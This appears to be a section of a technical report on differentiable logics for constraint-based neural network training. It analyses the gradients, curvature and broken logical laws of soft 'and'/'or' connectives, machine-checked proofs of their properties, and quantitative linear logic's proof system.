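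Leung and colleagues fix each time step's share of the gradient in advance. Their integral formula replaces the minimum over a time window with a weighted sum of the scores, which keeps the gradient from concentrating on a single time step. The formula gave smoother paths in their planning examples. But the sum doesn't approximate "always", because it can be positive even when a step fails. With equal weights, for example, five steps at 1 and one step at −1 give a positive total.

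### When improving a clause lowers the score

The weighted-mean "and" is A = Σ w_i·s_i. Raising s_k has two effects on it. The average rises by w_k for each unit, because that clause now contributes more. But the clause also loses weight to the others, and if it was above the average, this pulls the average down. Differentiating the weights gives −p·w_k·(s_k − A) for the second effect, so

∂A/∂s_k = w_k·[1 − p·(s_k − A)].

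The derivative is negative for any clause whose score is more than 1/p above the weighted mean. With scores of 0.2 and 0.5 and p = 10, the weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the weighted mean is 0.214. The second clause is 0.286 above the mean, so its derivative is 0.047 × (1 − 2.86), or about −0.088. The derivatives sum to 1, so the first clause's is 1.088. If the second clause improves from 0.5 to 0.6, the weighted mean falls from 0.214 to 0.207.

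That fall brings the score closer to the exact value of 0.2. The weighted mean is exact at a tie, too high at moderate gaps, and close to exact again at wide gaps, so the score has to fall as the gap grows from moderate to wide. Any formula for two clauses that is exact both at ties and in the limit of wide gaps has the same defect, unless it is the exact minimum. If it never fell as the better clause improved, it would have to equal the minimum at every gap. Log-sum-exp avoids this defect by being too low at ties, and log-mean-exp by being too high at wide gaps.

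With two clauses, the derivative with respect to the better clause is negative when the gap exceeds 1.28/p, but it never goes below about −0.10. This does little harm if the clauses depend on separate outputs, because the better clause drifts down slightly while the worse one rises about 11 times as fast. The drift stops once the gap narrows to 1.28/p.

However, the clauses share network weights, so a small negative derivative can reverse the direction of a training step. Suppose that raising one weight raises the clause at 0.2 at a rate of 0.05 and the clause at 0.5 at a rate of 1. Both clauses improve, but the weighted mean changes at a rate of 1.088 × 0.05 − 0.088 × 1 = −0.034, so training would lower the weight and make both clauses worse. Log-sum-exp changes at a rate of +0.095 here. Its derivatives are all positive, so a small change that improves every clause always improves the score.

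This problem is worse in rules with many clauses. When 999 clauses each score 0.69 above the single worst clause, again at p = 10, the worst clause has a derivative of 2.22. Each of the others has a derivative of only −0.0012, but together they sum to −1.22. More than a third of the total gradient magnitude therefore goes toward lowering the scores of the better clauses.

In a weighted-mean "or", any alternative more than 1/p below the mean has a negative derivative, so training pushes weak alternatives further down. Training then settles faster on the alternative that currently scores highest, which is unhelpful if that alternative is wrong. The sound pair of Gilpin and colleagues, log-sum-exp for "and" with the weighted mean for "or", has this problem. Replacing its "or" with log-mean-exp makes every derivative positive and keeps the guarantee that the rule holds whenever the score is 0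 or above, but the error is larger.

Applying the weighted mean to one score at a time also shrinks the gradient of the scores that enter early, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. When the scores are tied, each new score halves the shares of the earlier ones. Out of 20 time steps, the last to enter gets half the gradient and the first gets about 0.000002, whereas a single weighted mean would give each of them 0.05. The older library worked backwards through the signal, so the end of the motion, where a robot is often supposed to reach its goal, would get the least.

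### Sharpness limits the step size

Gradient descent assumes that the slope stays roughly the same over one step. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, determines how long a step can be. For log-sum-exp it follows from differentiating the weights once more. If the clause scores change at rates v_1 to v_n, the second derivative of the soft "and" is

−p·( Σ w_i·v_i² − (Σ w_i·v_i)² ),

which is −p times the weighted variance of the rates. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. If the rates form a vector of length 1, their squared range is at most 2, so the curvature is at most p/2. It reaches p/2 when two clauses tie, the rest are far better, and the two move in opposite directions. Where one clause is clearly the worst, the variance is close to 0 and the soft "and" is almost straight.

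The largest error of log-sum-exp is (log n)/p and its largest curvature is p/2, so their product is (log n)/2 for every p. Raising p to sharpen the connective therefore reduces the error but increases the curvature. The weighted mean has a smaller error than log-sum-exp but twice the curvature at a tie of two clauses. Sparsemax, the pair with a quadratic penalty γ, has an error of at most γ/2 and a curvature of at most 1/γ, so their product is at most 1/2 for any number of clauses. But it gives a weight of exactly 0 to any clause at least γ better than the worst, so shadowing returns for those clauses.

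In the earlier example with clause scores θ and 2 − 3θ, greater sharpness requires smaller steps. The scores change at rates 1 and −3, and their weights at the soft optimum are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted variance of the rates is therefore 3, and the curvature is 3p. With a step size η, each step multiplies a small error in θ by 1 − 3pη, so the error shrinks only if η is below 2/(3p). That limit is 0.067 at p = 10 and 0.0067 at p = 100.

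With step size η = 0.05 and sharpness p = 10, θ settles at 0.473, where the exact score is also 0.473. With the same step size and p = 100, a run starting at 0.48 cycles through roughly 0.53, 0.38, 0.43 and 0.48, and its exact score averages about 0.425. The sharper loss has the better optimum, at 0.497, but gradient descent does worse on it unless the step size is about ten times smaller.

The step-size limit of 2 divided by the curvature applies to plain gradient descent. Flinkow et al. and Badreddine et al. both train with versions of Adam, which rescales the step for each network weight, so the limit doesn't apply directly. Adam can still overshoot when a near-tie reverses the gradient within one step.

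### Why ties matter

Soft scores converge uniformly to exact scores as p grows, but their gradients do not converge uniformly. If one clause is the worst by a gap of g, the other n − 1 clauses have a total weight of at most (n − 1)·exp(−p·g), which quickly becomes negligible as p grows. When two clauses tie, each has a weight of 0.5 at every p. The exact minimum has no gradient at a tie, and Flinkow and colleagues use (1/2, 1/2) by convention when comparing soft gradients with exact ones.

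Near a tie, the weights depend on p times the gap between the clauses. Two clauses 1/p apart have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 whether p is 10 or 10,000. Raising p narrows the region in which the soft and exact gradients disagree but can't remove it, because the exact gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and a continuous gradient has to pass through all the values in between.

Training tends to move into that region because raising the worst clause brings it level with the next one, and the best compromise between two conflicting clauses often lies where they cross. In the example with θ, the weights at the soft optimum are 0.75 and 0.25 for every p, but the exact gradient there is (1, 0). The soft and exact gradients can therefore agree almost everywhere and still differ where training ends up, and this difference allows the soft version to converge.

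### Computing the weights safely

The remedy for overflow in the score also works for its gradient. With m as the lowest score, compute

w_i = exp(−p·(s_i − m)) / Σ exp(−p·(s_j − m)).

Without the subtraction, the exponentials of a rule satisfied by a wide margin can all round to 0, and the gradient becomes 0/0. One such undefined gradient spreads to every network weight at the next update. Badreddine and colleagues treat the subtracted number as a constant in their version. This doesn't change the gradient, even though the number depends on the scores, because the number appears once inside the logarithm and once outside, and the two derivatives cancel.

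Negation needs similar care when scores are logarithms of truth values. A network usually produces a truth value with the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and "not" then requires log(1 − S(x)). At x = 20 the correct answer is about −20, but single precision rounds S(20) to 1 and returns minus infinity. Badreddine and colleagues use the identity

log(1 − S(x)) = log S(x) − x,

together with the stable log-sigmoid function that standard libraries already provide. They derive a matching formula for networks that end in a softmax.

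### Starting soft and raising p

The gradients are a reason to start with a low p, when many clauses fail and all of them need training, and to raise it later, when the approximation error matters more. This practice is common, but there is little evidence for it.

| Source | Sharpness during training | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Badreddine and colleagues | rises in a straight line from 1 to 4 | clustering, digit sums, objects and their parts |
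| Kapoor and colleagues | rises along an S-shaped curve over 5,000 steps | fitting a time window to noisy signals |
| Leung and colleagues | may rise during gradient descent | practical advice |
| Flinkow and colleagues | fixed at 1, 2, 5 or 10 | image classifiers |

Badreddine and colleagues use their schedule in all three tasks, and their system does well, but they compare different operators and never test the schedule against a fixed p. Even the final setting, p = 4, is soft. The statement that a cluster contains some sample has a truth value of only about 0.19 when one of the 801 samples certainly belongs to it.

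Kapoor and colleagues' example has two adjustable numbers, the start and end of a time window in which a signal should stay positive. The search found the best window, which agreed with how they had generated the data. But they also raised the sharpness of the window's edges on the same kind of schedule as p, and they ran no comparison with fixed values, so the result doesn't show that the schedule for p helped.

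The closest thing to a test of this idea is the warm start from p = 10 to p = 1,000 that Takayama and colleagues used in their planner. They used two stages to plan a single path, and the formula for "or" also changed between the stages. The result supports the idea but doesn't establish it for neural networks.

A schedule for p can start at about 1 divided by the typical gap between clause scores, which spreads the gradient over several clauses, and rise to a target set by the error bound for the whole rule. The step size should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/p. Doubling all the network's outputs changes the gradient weights just as doubling p would, so the connective sharpens as the margins widen during training, even when p is fixed.

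Soft losses from different stages of a schedule aren't comparable. For three tied clauses, raising p from 1 to 10 raises the log-sum-exp "and" by 0.99 even if the network doesn't change. The exact score is better for choosing which saved version of the network to keep.

### Balancing the rule against the data

Flinkow and colleagues keep the rule loss in balance with the prediction loss by recomputing its factor λ during training as

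λ = 0.5 · (length of the prediction gradient) / (length of the rule gradient).

The scaled rule gradient is always half as long as the prediction gradient. The same ratio of 0.5 is used for every logic, without further tuning, so that no logic benefits from having larger gradients.

This scaling cancels any overall factor in the rule's gradient, including the fading that the constant clause produces in the classification rule. If the whole batch satisfies that rule comfortably, λ grows until the tiny gradient has its usual length again. The fading still affects the balance within the batch, because images that break the rule contribute far more to the sum than images that satisfy it. The scaling doesn't help a clause whose weight is negligible beside its neighbours', since it multiplies them all equally. If the rule's gradient is almost 0, the formula can amplify rounding errors, so λ needs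 an upper limit. Flinkow and colleagues state that λ lies between 0 and 1, but under their formula it exceeds 1 whenever the rule gradient is less than half as long as the prediction gradient.

The robotics papers use fixed factors and stop penalizing a rule once it holds by a required margin m. For a score s, Leung and colleagues use the loss max(0, m − s), with m = 0.05 in their planning example, and Kapoor and colleagues use the same loss with m = 0. This cut-off keeps the loss from favoring ever wider margins. For a neural network, the cut-off should apply only when updating the weights. The search for bad inputs should use the score without the cut-off, because the cut-off makes the loss flat where rules are satisfied, like the loss in DL2.

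## Logical laws that softening breaks

Repeating a clause or moving brackets doesn't change a rule's score under exact minimum and maximum. Every soft connective breaks some of the laws behind this, so two equivalent versions of a rule can give different losses and gradients.

The table shows which logical laws still hold after softening. Each column uses one formula for "and" and derives "or" from it by negation. The last column uses the connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas.

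| Law | Exact | Log-sum-exp | Log-mean-exp | Weighted mean | Varnai and Dimarogonas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity: order doesn't matter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| De Morgan's laws | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Associativity: brackets don't matter | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Idempotence: "A and A" equals A | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Absorption: "A and (A or B)" equals A | yes | no | no | no | no |
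| Distributivity of "and" over "or" | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A clause with an unlimited score changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Improving a clause never lowers the score | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

### How much log-sum-exp loses

If A has the score s, log-sum-exp scores "A and A" at

−(1/p) log( 2·exp(−p·s) ) = s − (log 2)/p.

At p = 10, the soft minimum gives "A and A" a value 0.069 lower than that of A alone. With k copies of A, the value is lower by (log k)/p. The soft maximum makes the value of "A or A" higher by the same amount, so repetition alone can make a false statement count as true.

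The other two failures are easier to see with a = exp(p·s), b = exp(p·t) and c = exp(p·u), for clauses A, B and C with scores s, t and u. In these units "or" is addition, and "and" turns a and b into ab/(a + b). "A and (A or B)" becomes a(a + b)/(2a + b), which corresponds to a score of

s − (1/p) log( 1 + a/(a + b) ).

Under the absorption law, "A and (A or B)" should have the same score as A, which we call s. With log-sum-exp soft minimum and maximum of sharpness p, its score is lower than s. The shortfall is almost 0 when B scores far above A, 0.405/p when they tie, and close to (log 2)/p when B scores far below A.

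Softening breaks distributivity, the law that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". The first form gives a(b + c)/(a + b + c), and the second gives ab/(a + b) + ac/(a + c). The second is always larger because its denominators are smaller, but never more than twice the first. The expanded form therefore scores higher by up to (log 2)/p, or up to (log n)/p with n alternatives.

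Replacing minimum and maximum with log-sum-exp breaks idempotence, and therefore absorption, since the absorption laws imply idempotence. "And" also need not distribute over "or". Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge this later in their paper, although their introduction says that idempotence is the only logically relevant property lost. As they say, addition does distribute over both connectives, so adding 0.1 to every clause adds exactly 0.1 to the result. An engineer who wants a uniform safety margin can therefore subtract it from each clause or from the whole rule, with the same effect.

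### Brackets that act as weights

Log-mean-exp and the weighted mean return s for "A and A", but their results depend on the order in which a program combines clauses. For example, the order matters for three clauses that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at p = 10.

| Formula | All three at once | First two, then the third | Last two, then the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
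| Log-mean-exp | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.147 |
| Weighted mean | 0.142 | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| Exact | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With log-mean-exp, this happens because each two-part bracket around a clause halves its weight in the average. In the third column, the first two clauses each have a quarter of the weight and the third has half. The third clause therefore receives 17% of the gradient, compared with 9% without brackets and 5% in the last column.

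An engineer can also use log-mean-exp's dependence on grouping on purpose. In Badreddine and colleagues' work, 57 general rules outweighed the three that carried labels. Taking the log-mean-exp of each group separately, then of the two results, would have given the groups equal weight in the average. Grouping alone can't do this with log-sum-exp, because it doesn't change the result.

### One rule, two losses

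Suppose a robot must stay clear of an obstacle and reach region 1 or region 2. The rule can mention the obstacle once:

clear and (region 1 or region 2)

or twice:

(clear and region 1) or (clear and region 2).

The exact scores are identical. The table gives the log-sum-exp scores at p = 10 for two plans. In the first, all three clauses hold by a margin of 0.02. In the second, the robot clips the obstacle by 0.05 but reaches both regions with a score of 1.

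| Plan | Exact | Obstacle mentioned once | Obstacle mentioned twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clauses at 0.02 | 0.020 | −0.021 | 0.020 |
| Obstacle at −0.05, regions at 1 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0.019 |

A plan that satisfies the rule fails under the short version, and a plan that collides passes under the long version. Both branches of the long version fail by 0.05. This is a single violation, but the soft "or" counts it as two near-misses.

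The gradients also differ. For the first plan, the obstacle clause gets 67% of the gradient in the short version and 50% in the long one. With ten tied regions instead of two, it gets 91% and 50%. Gradient descent would therefore move the robot differently depending on how the rule is written.

A pair of connectives with one-way soundness, such as log-sum-exp for "and" with log-mean-exp for "or", would not give the collision a passing score in either version, but it can still give the two versions different scores and gradients.

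Some ways of rewriting a rule leave its loss unchanged. The die rule "exactly one of faces 1 and 6" can be written as "(1 or 6) and (not 1 or not 6)", or as "(1 and not 6) or (6 and not 1)". With a = exp(p·y1) and b = exp(p·y6), log-sum-exp turns both into (a + b)/(1 + ab), so the losses agree for every input. This agreement is specific to that rule, and I wouldn't count on it for others.

### Writing rules for training

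Affeldt and colleagues argue that idempotence matters in practice because, without it, duplicated data can influence training. Log-sum-exp can still work well if the program simplifies each rule before turning it into a loss.

- Rewrite the rule in negation normal form first. This exposes hidden duplicates: "if A then B" and "if not B then not A" both become "(not A) or B".
- Remove repeated clauses. A loop over all ordered pairs of opposite faces, for example, produces both (1, 6) and (6, 1).
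- Remove clauses that absorption makes redundant. In "A and (A or B)", the second part adds nothing.
- Merge an "and" directly inside another "and", and do the same for "or". Log-sum-exp gives the same result either way, but the other formulas then treat all the clauses alike. Keep a bracket only if its effect on the weights is intended.
- Avoid expanding "and" over "or". Expansion copies clauses, and it can make a rule enormous: an "and" of 20 two-way "or"s becomes an "or" of 1,048,576 "and"s.

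An experiment's record should include the chosen form as well as p, because a loss of 0.05 under one form isn't comparable with the same loss under another.

Tidying doesn't remove redundancy that comes from arithmetic. "a ≥ b and b ≥ c" already implies a ≥ c, so adding a ≥ c as a third clause doesn't change the meaning. But it can change the score. If a − b and b − c are both −1, then a − c is −2, and the added clause lowers even the exact score from −1 to −2. The lattice laws guarantee an unchanged score only for rewrites that treat each comparison as indivisible.

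### Three properties that can't coexist

A better formula would not rescue all the laws. No "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue this from two sets of clause scores,

{1, 1, 1 + ε} and {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε},

where ε is a small positive number. If "and" is associative, a program may combine any two neighbouring clauses first. In the first set, idempotence reduces 1 and 1 to a single 1. In the second, it reduces the two copies of 1 + ε to one. Both sets shrink to {1, 1 + ε}, so they must have the same score. Yet the second set is better in one clause, and shadow-lifting is supposed to reward that.

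The size of the missing reward follows from the connective's slopes where all three clauses score 1. By idempotence, raising all three scores by ε raises the result by ε. If the connective is smooth there and treats the clauses alike, each slope must be 1/3. The two sets should then score about 1 + ε/3 and 1 + 2ε/3.

The conflict that Varnai and Dimarogonas describe between shadow-lifting and associativity arises only if the operator must also be idempotent. Log-sum-exp and the sum used in DL2 are both associative and shadow-lifting, but neither is idempotent.

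Their definition of shadow-lifting is fairly weak, because it requires positive slopes only at points where all the clauses have the same nonzero score. The two QLL papers from 2026, by Flinkow and colleagues and by Capucci and colleagues, require the connective to be differentiable and strictly increasing in every clause, whatever the scores of the other clauses. Under that stronger definition, the impossibility has an even shorter proof, which doesn't use derivatives. Let f(s, t) be the score of an "and" with two clauses.

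1. Associativity and idempotence give f(s, f(s, t)) = f(f(s, s), t) = f(s, t).
2. If f is strictly increasing in its second input, equal outputs require equal inputs, so f(s, t) = t.
3. The same steps on the other side start from f(f(s, t), t) = f(s, t) and give f(s, t) = s.

The last two lines contradict each other whenever s and t differ.

Every design in use lacks idempotence, associativity or shadow-lifting. The exact minimum lacks shadow-lifting. Log-sum-exp, the DL2 sum and the fuzzy product lack idempotence, while log-mean-exp, the weighted mean and Varnai and Dimarogonas's own connective lack associativity. I think idempotence is usually the least harmful to lose, because a program can delete duplicate clauses before training, whereas no similar step can supply a natural way to group the clauses. But deletion only works for exact copies, and near-copies, such as clauses for neighbouring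 time steps, still reduce the influence of other clauses under log-sum-exp.

### The Varnai–Dimarogonas connective

Varnai and Dimarogonas built their connective to keep idempotence and two-way soundness, with shadow-lifting in their sense. Let m be the lowest of the scores s_1 to s_n, and measure each clause's lead as a fraction of m:

r_i = (s_i − m)/m.

The score of the "and" depends on the sign of m.

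- If m > 0, it is Σ s_i·exp(−p·r_i) / Σ exp(−p·r_i).
- If m < 0, it is Σ m·exp(r_i)·exp(p·r_i) / Σ exp(p·r_i).
- If m = 0, it is 0.

The symbol ν denotes the sharpness p. When m is positive, the formula is a weighted mean that gives lower scores more weight. When m is negative, the formula first replaces each score with m·exp(r_i), which lies between m and 0.

The replacement matters when one clause is violated and a few others are satisfied. For scores of −0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the ordinary weighted mean at p = 3 is +0.049, so the conjunction counts as satisfied even though the first clause is violated. The Varnai–Dimarogonas connective gives −0.1 to seven decimal places.

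Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every score by 100. This leaves each r_i unchanged and multiplies the result by 100, so the gradient is split among the clauses as before. This property is called scale invariance. With log-sum-exp, the same switch would make the connective 100 times sharper.

In exchange, shifting all the clause values by the same amount changes the clauses' weights. With clause values of 1 and 1.1 and p = 3, the better clause has 43% of the weight. Subtracting 0.99 from both values reduces its weight to about 10⁻¹³. Shadowing therefore returns just as a rule is about to be satisfied.

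As p grows, the weight of every clause that scores above the lowest tends to 0, and the result tends to the minimum. For positive scores, the formula is the ordinary weighted mean with sharpness p/m, so with two clauses it overstates the minimum by at most 0.28·m/p, or 9% of m at p = 3.

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the connective at p = 3 on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions. They ran a reinforcement learning method 25 times for each combination of score and level of guidance towards the solution. With weak or strong guidance, the new score and the exact score both led to a feasible plan in every run, and the new one satisfied the task 20–25% sooner. Without guidance, the new score succeeded in 15 runs (60%) and the exact score in 21 (84%). Chance could explain this difference, but the result is no evidence that shadow-lifting helps a learner find the right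 solution unaided. The task was also small, with only two regions.

### A better clause, a lower score

For positive scores, the connective, like the weighted mean, can fall when a clause above the lowest improves. Its sharpness is p/m, where m is the lowest score, so the slope for such a clause turns negative once its score exceeds the overall score by more than m/p, which is m/3 at p = 3. The table shows how the overall score changes for two clauses at p = 3 as the better one improves.

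| Lead of the better clause | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest clause at 1 | 1.000 | 1.093 | 1.047 | 1.005 |
| Lowest clause at −1 | −1.000 | −0.924 | −0.970 | −0.998 |

A satisfied "and" can lose score when a well-satisfied clause improves. For example, raising the clause from 1.4 to 2 lowers the score from 1.093 to 1.047. A violated "and" can lose score in the same way. In the positive case, raising the lowest clause always raises the score, because it lifts the average and also lowers p/m, which shifts weight towards the higher clauses.

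Varnai and Dimarogonas knew about the fall and proved that it follows from their requirements. Shadow-lifting means that raising one of several tied clauses raises the score. Their other requirements, which include two-way soundness and scale invariance, make the score return to the minimum as that clause grows without limit, so the score must fall somewhere along the way. They even consider this shape useful because it rewards small gains more than very large ones, encouraging the clauses to rise together.

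The connective meets Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition of shadow-lifting, which only concerns ties, because each of n clauses has a slope of 1/n there. It fails the definition in the QLL papers because it isn't strictly increasing everywhere. Flinkow and colleagues mark it as shadow-lifting in their comparison of logics, but their experiments with it provide little evidence about whether strictly positive slopes help.

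They also plot its gradient beside that of log-sum-exp and find that it departs much further from the exact gradient. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because they set both sharpness parameters to 2 even though the Varnai–Dimarogonas parameter is relative to the worst clause's score. The two settings match only where that score has an absolute value of 1.

### Machine-checked proofs

Hand proofs about these connectives involve many cases, and some published proofs were wrong. In 2024, *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* put six logics into a common syntax and checked their properties by computer. In February 2026, Affeldt and colleagues extended the work to over 9,000 lines of Rocq, the new name for Coq.

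The 2024 work exposed errors in the team's earlier paper. Yager logic, a fuzzy logic with an adjustable exponent, is not sound, and neither is the Łukasiewicz logic that it generalises. The team had assumed that Yager logic was sound because similar logics were. The loss of idempotence is enough by itself to make a false statement come out true. The team's formula for comparisons gives the false statement "3 ≤ 1" a truth value of 0.5, and Łukasiewicz "or" adds truth values up to a ceiling of 1, so "3 ≤ 1 or 3 ≤ 1" comes out as fully true. The team had also never proved that their scaled comparisons stay between 0 and 1, and found mistakes when they tried.

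Both formalisations complete the proof that the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective is shadow-lifting at ties. The original paper proves the case for one sign of m and says the other is similar. The computer proof covers both formulas and approaches the tie from above and below. It uses L'Hôpital's rule, which finds the limit of a ratio from the derivatives of its two parts. The team had to add this rule to the proof library.

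The original proof covers negative m and omits positive m, although both formalisation papers say the reverse. The formal definition, as printed, considers only ties at positive scores, whereas Varnai and Dimarogonas also include negative ones. The 2024 lemma applies the formula for negative m at a positive score, where the connective would use the formula for positive m. The conclusion still holds, because the same algebra gives a slope of 1/n at negative ties.

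Affeldt and colleagues conjecture that shadow-lifting still holds without the restriction to ties. This is true for the DL2 sum, where every slope is 1, but false for the Varnai–Dimarogonas connective. With clauses at 1 and 2 and p = 3, that connective gives the better clause a slope of −0.088. Both papers also say in one place that the clash between idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting is proved, and in another that it is conjectured. The proof above establishes the clash for strictly increasing connectives.

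The main new result of 2026 about this connective is a formal proof that it tends to the minimum as p goes to infinity, for both positive and negative m. The limiting logic regains associativity, absorption and distributivity, but loses shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that p could be used to switch between the two sets of properties, but a network trains at one value of p at a time, so it never has both sets at once.

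They also give the limiting logic a sequent calculus, a standard kind of proof system, though without rules for negation. Each line has the form "A, B, C ⊢ D", meaning that the assumptions A, B and C together lead to D. They give no such calculus for finite p and expect that one would need quite different methods, because the connective isn't associative. The usual rules regroup assumptions freely, and at finite p each regrouping could change the score. They don't prove that different methods are needed, but they suggest starting from existing logics without associativity. Log-sum-exp is associative, so QLL avoids this particular obstacle.

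## Giving every loss value a logical meaning

Suppose the average rule loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2 during training. DL2's loss is provably 0 exactly when the rule holds, but the proof covers only that case and gives no meaning to 0.3 or 0.2. A loss of 0.3 can come from a single comparison that misses by 0.3, an "and" of three comparisons that each miss by 0.1, or an "or" of two comparisons that miss by 0.5 and 0.6.

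Capucci and colleagues consider such a guarantee of little use because "in practice, the loss is never exactly 0". That is fair for an average over thousands of images, which is 0 only if the rule holds for every one of them, but DL2's loss on a single image does reach 0 as soon as the rule holds. They also argue that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong target. If a robustness rule lets an output move by at most 0.1, a network whose output moves by 0.099 passes and one whose output moves by 0.101 fails, though the two behave almost identically.

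An exact loss measures a distance. If the die rule has an exact loss of 0.3, at least one output must move by 0.3 or more before the rule holds. A soft loss gives this distance only to within the smoothing error. Quantitative linear logic (QLL) gives the soft loss its own meaning at any sharpness by assigning numbers to proofs as well as to statements.

### Two kinds of "and"

In ordinary logic, a proof can use the same fact any number of times. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats facts as resources that are used up in a proof. It therefore has two kinds of "and", depending on whether both parts use the same resources.

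Capucci and colleagues illustrate QLL with prices. If a pizza costs 5 euros and a soda costs 2, one euro converts into pizza at a rate of 1/5 and into soda at a rate of 1/2. If one euro goes towards the pizza and a separate euro towards the soda, QLL multiplies the rates and gets 1/10. If both must come from the same money, in ordinary linear logic the buyer can choose either item and so needs enough for the more expensive one. The rate is then the minimum, 1/5. QLL softens that minimum with the harmonic power sum. At p = 1 this gives 1/(5 + 2) = 1/7, the rate for buying one of each.

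These rates are truth values and their logarithms are scores, so in terms of scores, QLL's two kinds of "and" are addition and log-sum-exp. The names in the literature are confusing because linear logicians call the connectives that become log-sum-exp in QLL "additive" and the ones that become addition of scores "multiplicative". Flinkow and colleagues instead call them "non-linear" and "linear", respectively.

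Training rules use the log-sum-exp "and" instead of addition. If they added clause values, values of 2 and −1 would total 1, and the rule would pass with one clause broken.

Addition is still useful for implication. In QLL, the score of "A implies B" is B's score minus A's, so the comparison a ≥ b is the implication "b implies a". Because this implication compares degrees of truth, it can fail where an ordinary "if" holds. For example, the rule "if the network reports face 1, it does not report face 6" holds when y1 = −1 and y6 = 2, because the network doesn't report face 1. Written as "(not face 1) or (not face 6)", the rule has an exact score of 1, but QLL's implication scores −2 − (−1) = −1. Flinkow and colleagues use the same comparison of scores to define when an implication is true or false, so the difference doesn't show up in their soundness proof. An engineer who means an ordinary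 "if" should write it with "not" and "or".

Flinkow and colleagues say that any logic with numerical truth values must treat them as resources that can't be freely copied. The exact minimum is a counterexample, since it gives "A and A" the same score as A. The claim holds for log-sum-exp, which lowers the score with each added copy of A.

### Proofs that carry numbers

QLL's proof system is a sequent calculus, with lines such as "A, B ⊢ C". Affeldt and colleagues had already given DL2 a sound calculus of this kind, in which a line is either provable or not. In QLL, every proof also has a number, called its validity.

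A proof is a tree with axioms at the top. The axiom "A ⊢ A" has validity 1, and each rule of the system specifies how to combine the numbers above it. The soft "or" has two rules:

- To prove "A or B", combine a proof of A and a proof of B from the same assumptions, using the power sum. At p = 1 this is ordinary addition.
- To use "A or B" as an assumption, show that the conclusion follows from A and that it follows from B, and combine the two validities with the harmonic power sum.

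The rule for proving "A or B" requires a proof of each, but often only one exists. QLL therefore accepts any line as an axiom with validity 0, which can replace the missing proof without adding to the total.

Capucci and colleagues work through a proof that "A or A" leads to A, at p = 1. The rule for using an "or" needs two proofs that A leads to A. Both are axioms with validity 1, so the result is

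1/(1/1 + 1/1) = 1/2.

The provability of a line is the highest validity that any of its proofs reaches. When A is a basic statement, no proof of the implication from "A or A" to A has a validity above 1/2. This is because the system is sound, meaning that a line's provability never exceeds the truth value it gets from actual scores. If A scores s, then "A or A" scores s + log 2 at p = 1, so the implication scores −log 2, which is a truth value of 1/2.

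Idempotence fails in the proof system too. For general p the provability is 2^(−1/p), a loss of (log 2)/p. In the other direction, A leads to "A or A" with provability 2 at p = 1, because both branches contribute. Chaining the two proofs multiplies their validities and gives 1, the same as the axiom "A ⊢ A".

A numbered proof also bounds one loss by another. If a proof that A leads to B has validity r, then for every network and every input, B's loss exceeds A's by at most log(1/r). Any such proof gives a bound, even if a better proof exists.

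### What the theorems provide

The rule for chaining proofs is called "cut". If A leads to B and B leads to C, the rule lets us conclude that A leads to C, with a validity found by multiplying the validities of the two steps. Here B works like a lemma. Capucci and colleagues prove cut-elimination, which means that removing this rule doesn't change what can be proved. A step-by-step procedure turns any proof with lemmas into one without them whose validity is at least as high.

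A lemma can lower a proof's validity. Suppose A and B each lead to C with validity 1, and a proof goes from A to C through the lemma "A or B". At p = 1, the step from A to the lemma has validity 1 + 0 = 1 and the step from the lemma to C has validity 1/2, so the whole proof has validity 1/2. Eliminating the lemma leaves the direct proof from A to C, which has validity 1.

Without lemmas, a proof contains only parts of the statement it proves. A program then has finitely many proofs to check, so it can compute the provability exactly and find a proof that attains it. The theorem also shows that the system is consistent, because the only remaining way to prove "false" is the axiom with validity 0.

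Cut-elimination also restricts the choice of formulas, because it requires multiplication to distribute over the operation used for "or", as in a(b + c) = ab + ac. Capucci and colleagues say that once multiplication is fixed, power sums are the only choice, and these become log-sum-exp when written in terms of scores. Log-mean-exp also satisfies distributivity, but it isn't associative.

Capucci and colleagues report that Bailitis and others have formalised QLL in Rocq. The formalisation extends an existing one of linear logic with a function that computes the validity of a proof. Its cut-elimination argument has the same structure as the older one, plus a part showing that validity doesn't fall.

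Another theorem states that provability at sharpness p tends to provability in the exact logic as p grows. For "A or A leads to A", the value is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.933 at p = 10 and 0.993 at p = 100, and it tends to 1. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. For a rule evaluated on a network's outputs, the nested error bound gives one, because each level with n clauses changes the truth value by a factor of at most n^(1/p).

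### From a loss to a provability

The adequacy theorem connects this proof system to training. Fix one input and run the network on it. Each output then becomes an axiom: "face 1" gets the validity exp(y1), and "not face 1" gets exp(−y1). For a rule with soft loss L at that input, the theorem states that

exp(−L) = the provability of the rule from these axioms.

Capucci and colleagues give an output y the truth value exp(−y), so a higher output counts as less true. The version above follows this report's convention instead, and the theorem still applies to it because the proof works for any starting values.

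Take the rule "exactly one of faces 1 and 6" with outputs y1 = 2.0 and y6 = 0.5, at p = 1.

| Statement | Calculation | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | exp(2.0) | 7.39 |
| Face 6 | exp(0.5) | 1.65 |
| Face 1 or face 6 | 7.39 + 1.65 | 9.04 |
| Not face 1 or not face 6 | 1/7.39 + 1/1.65 | 0.742 |
| Whole rule | 1/(1/9.04 + 1/0.742) | 0.686 |

The loss is −log 0.686, or 0.377, the same value the log-sum-exp formulas give directly. The proof in the table has the same structure as the rule, so computing its validity repeats the computation of the loss. By the theorem, no other proof from these axioms has a higher validity.

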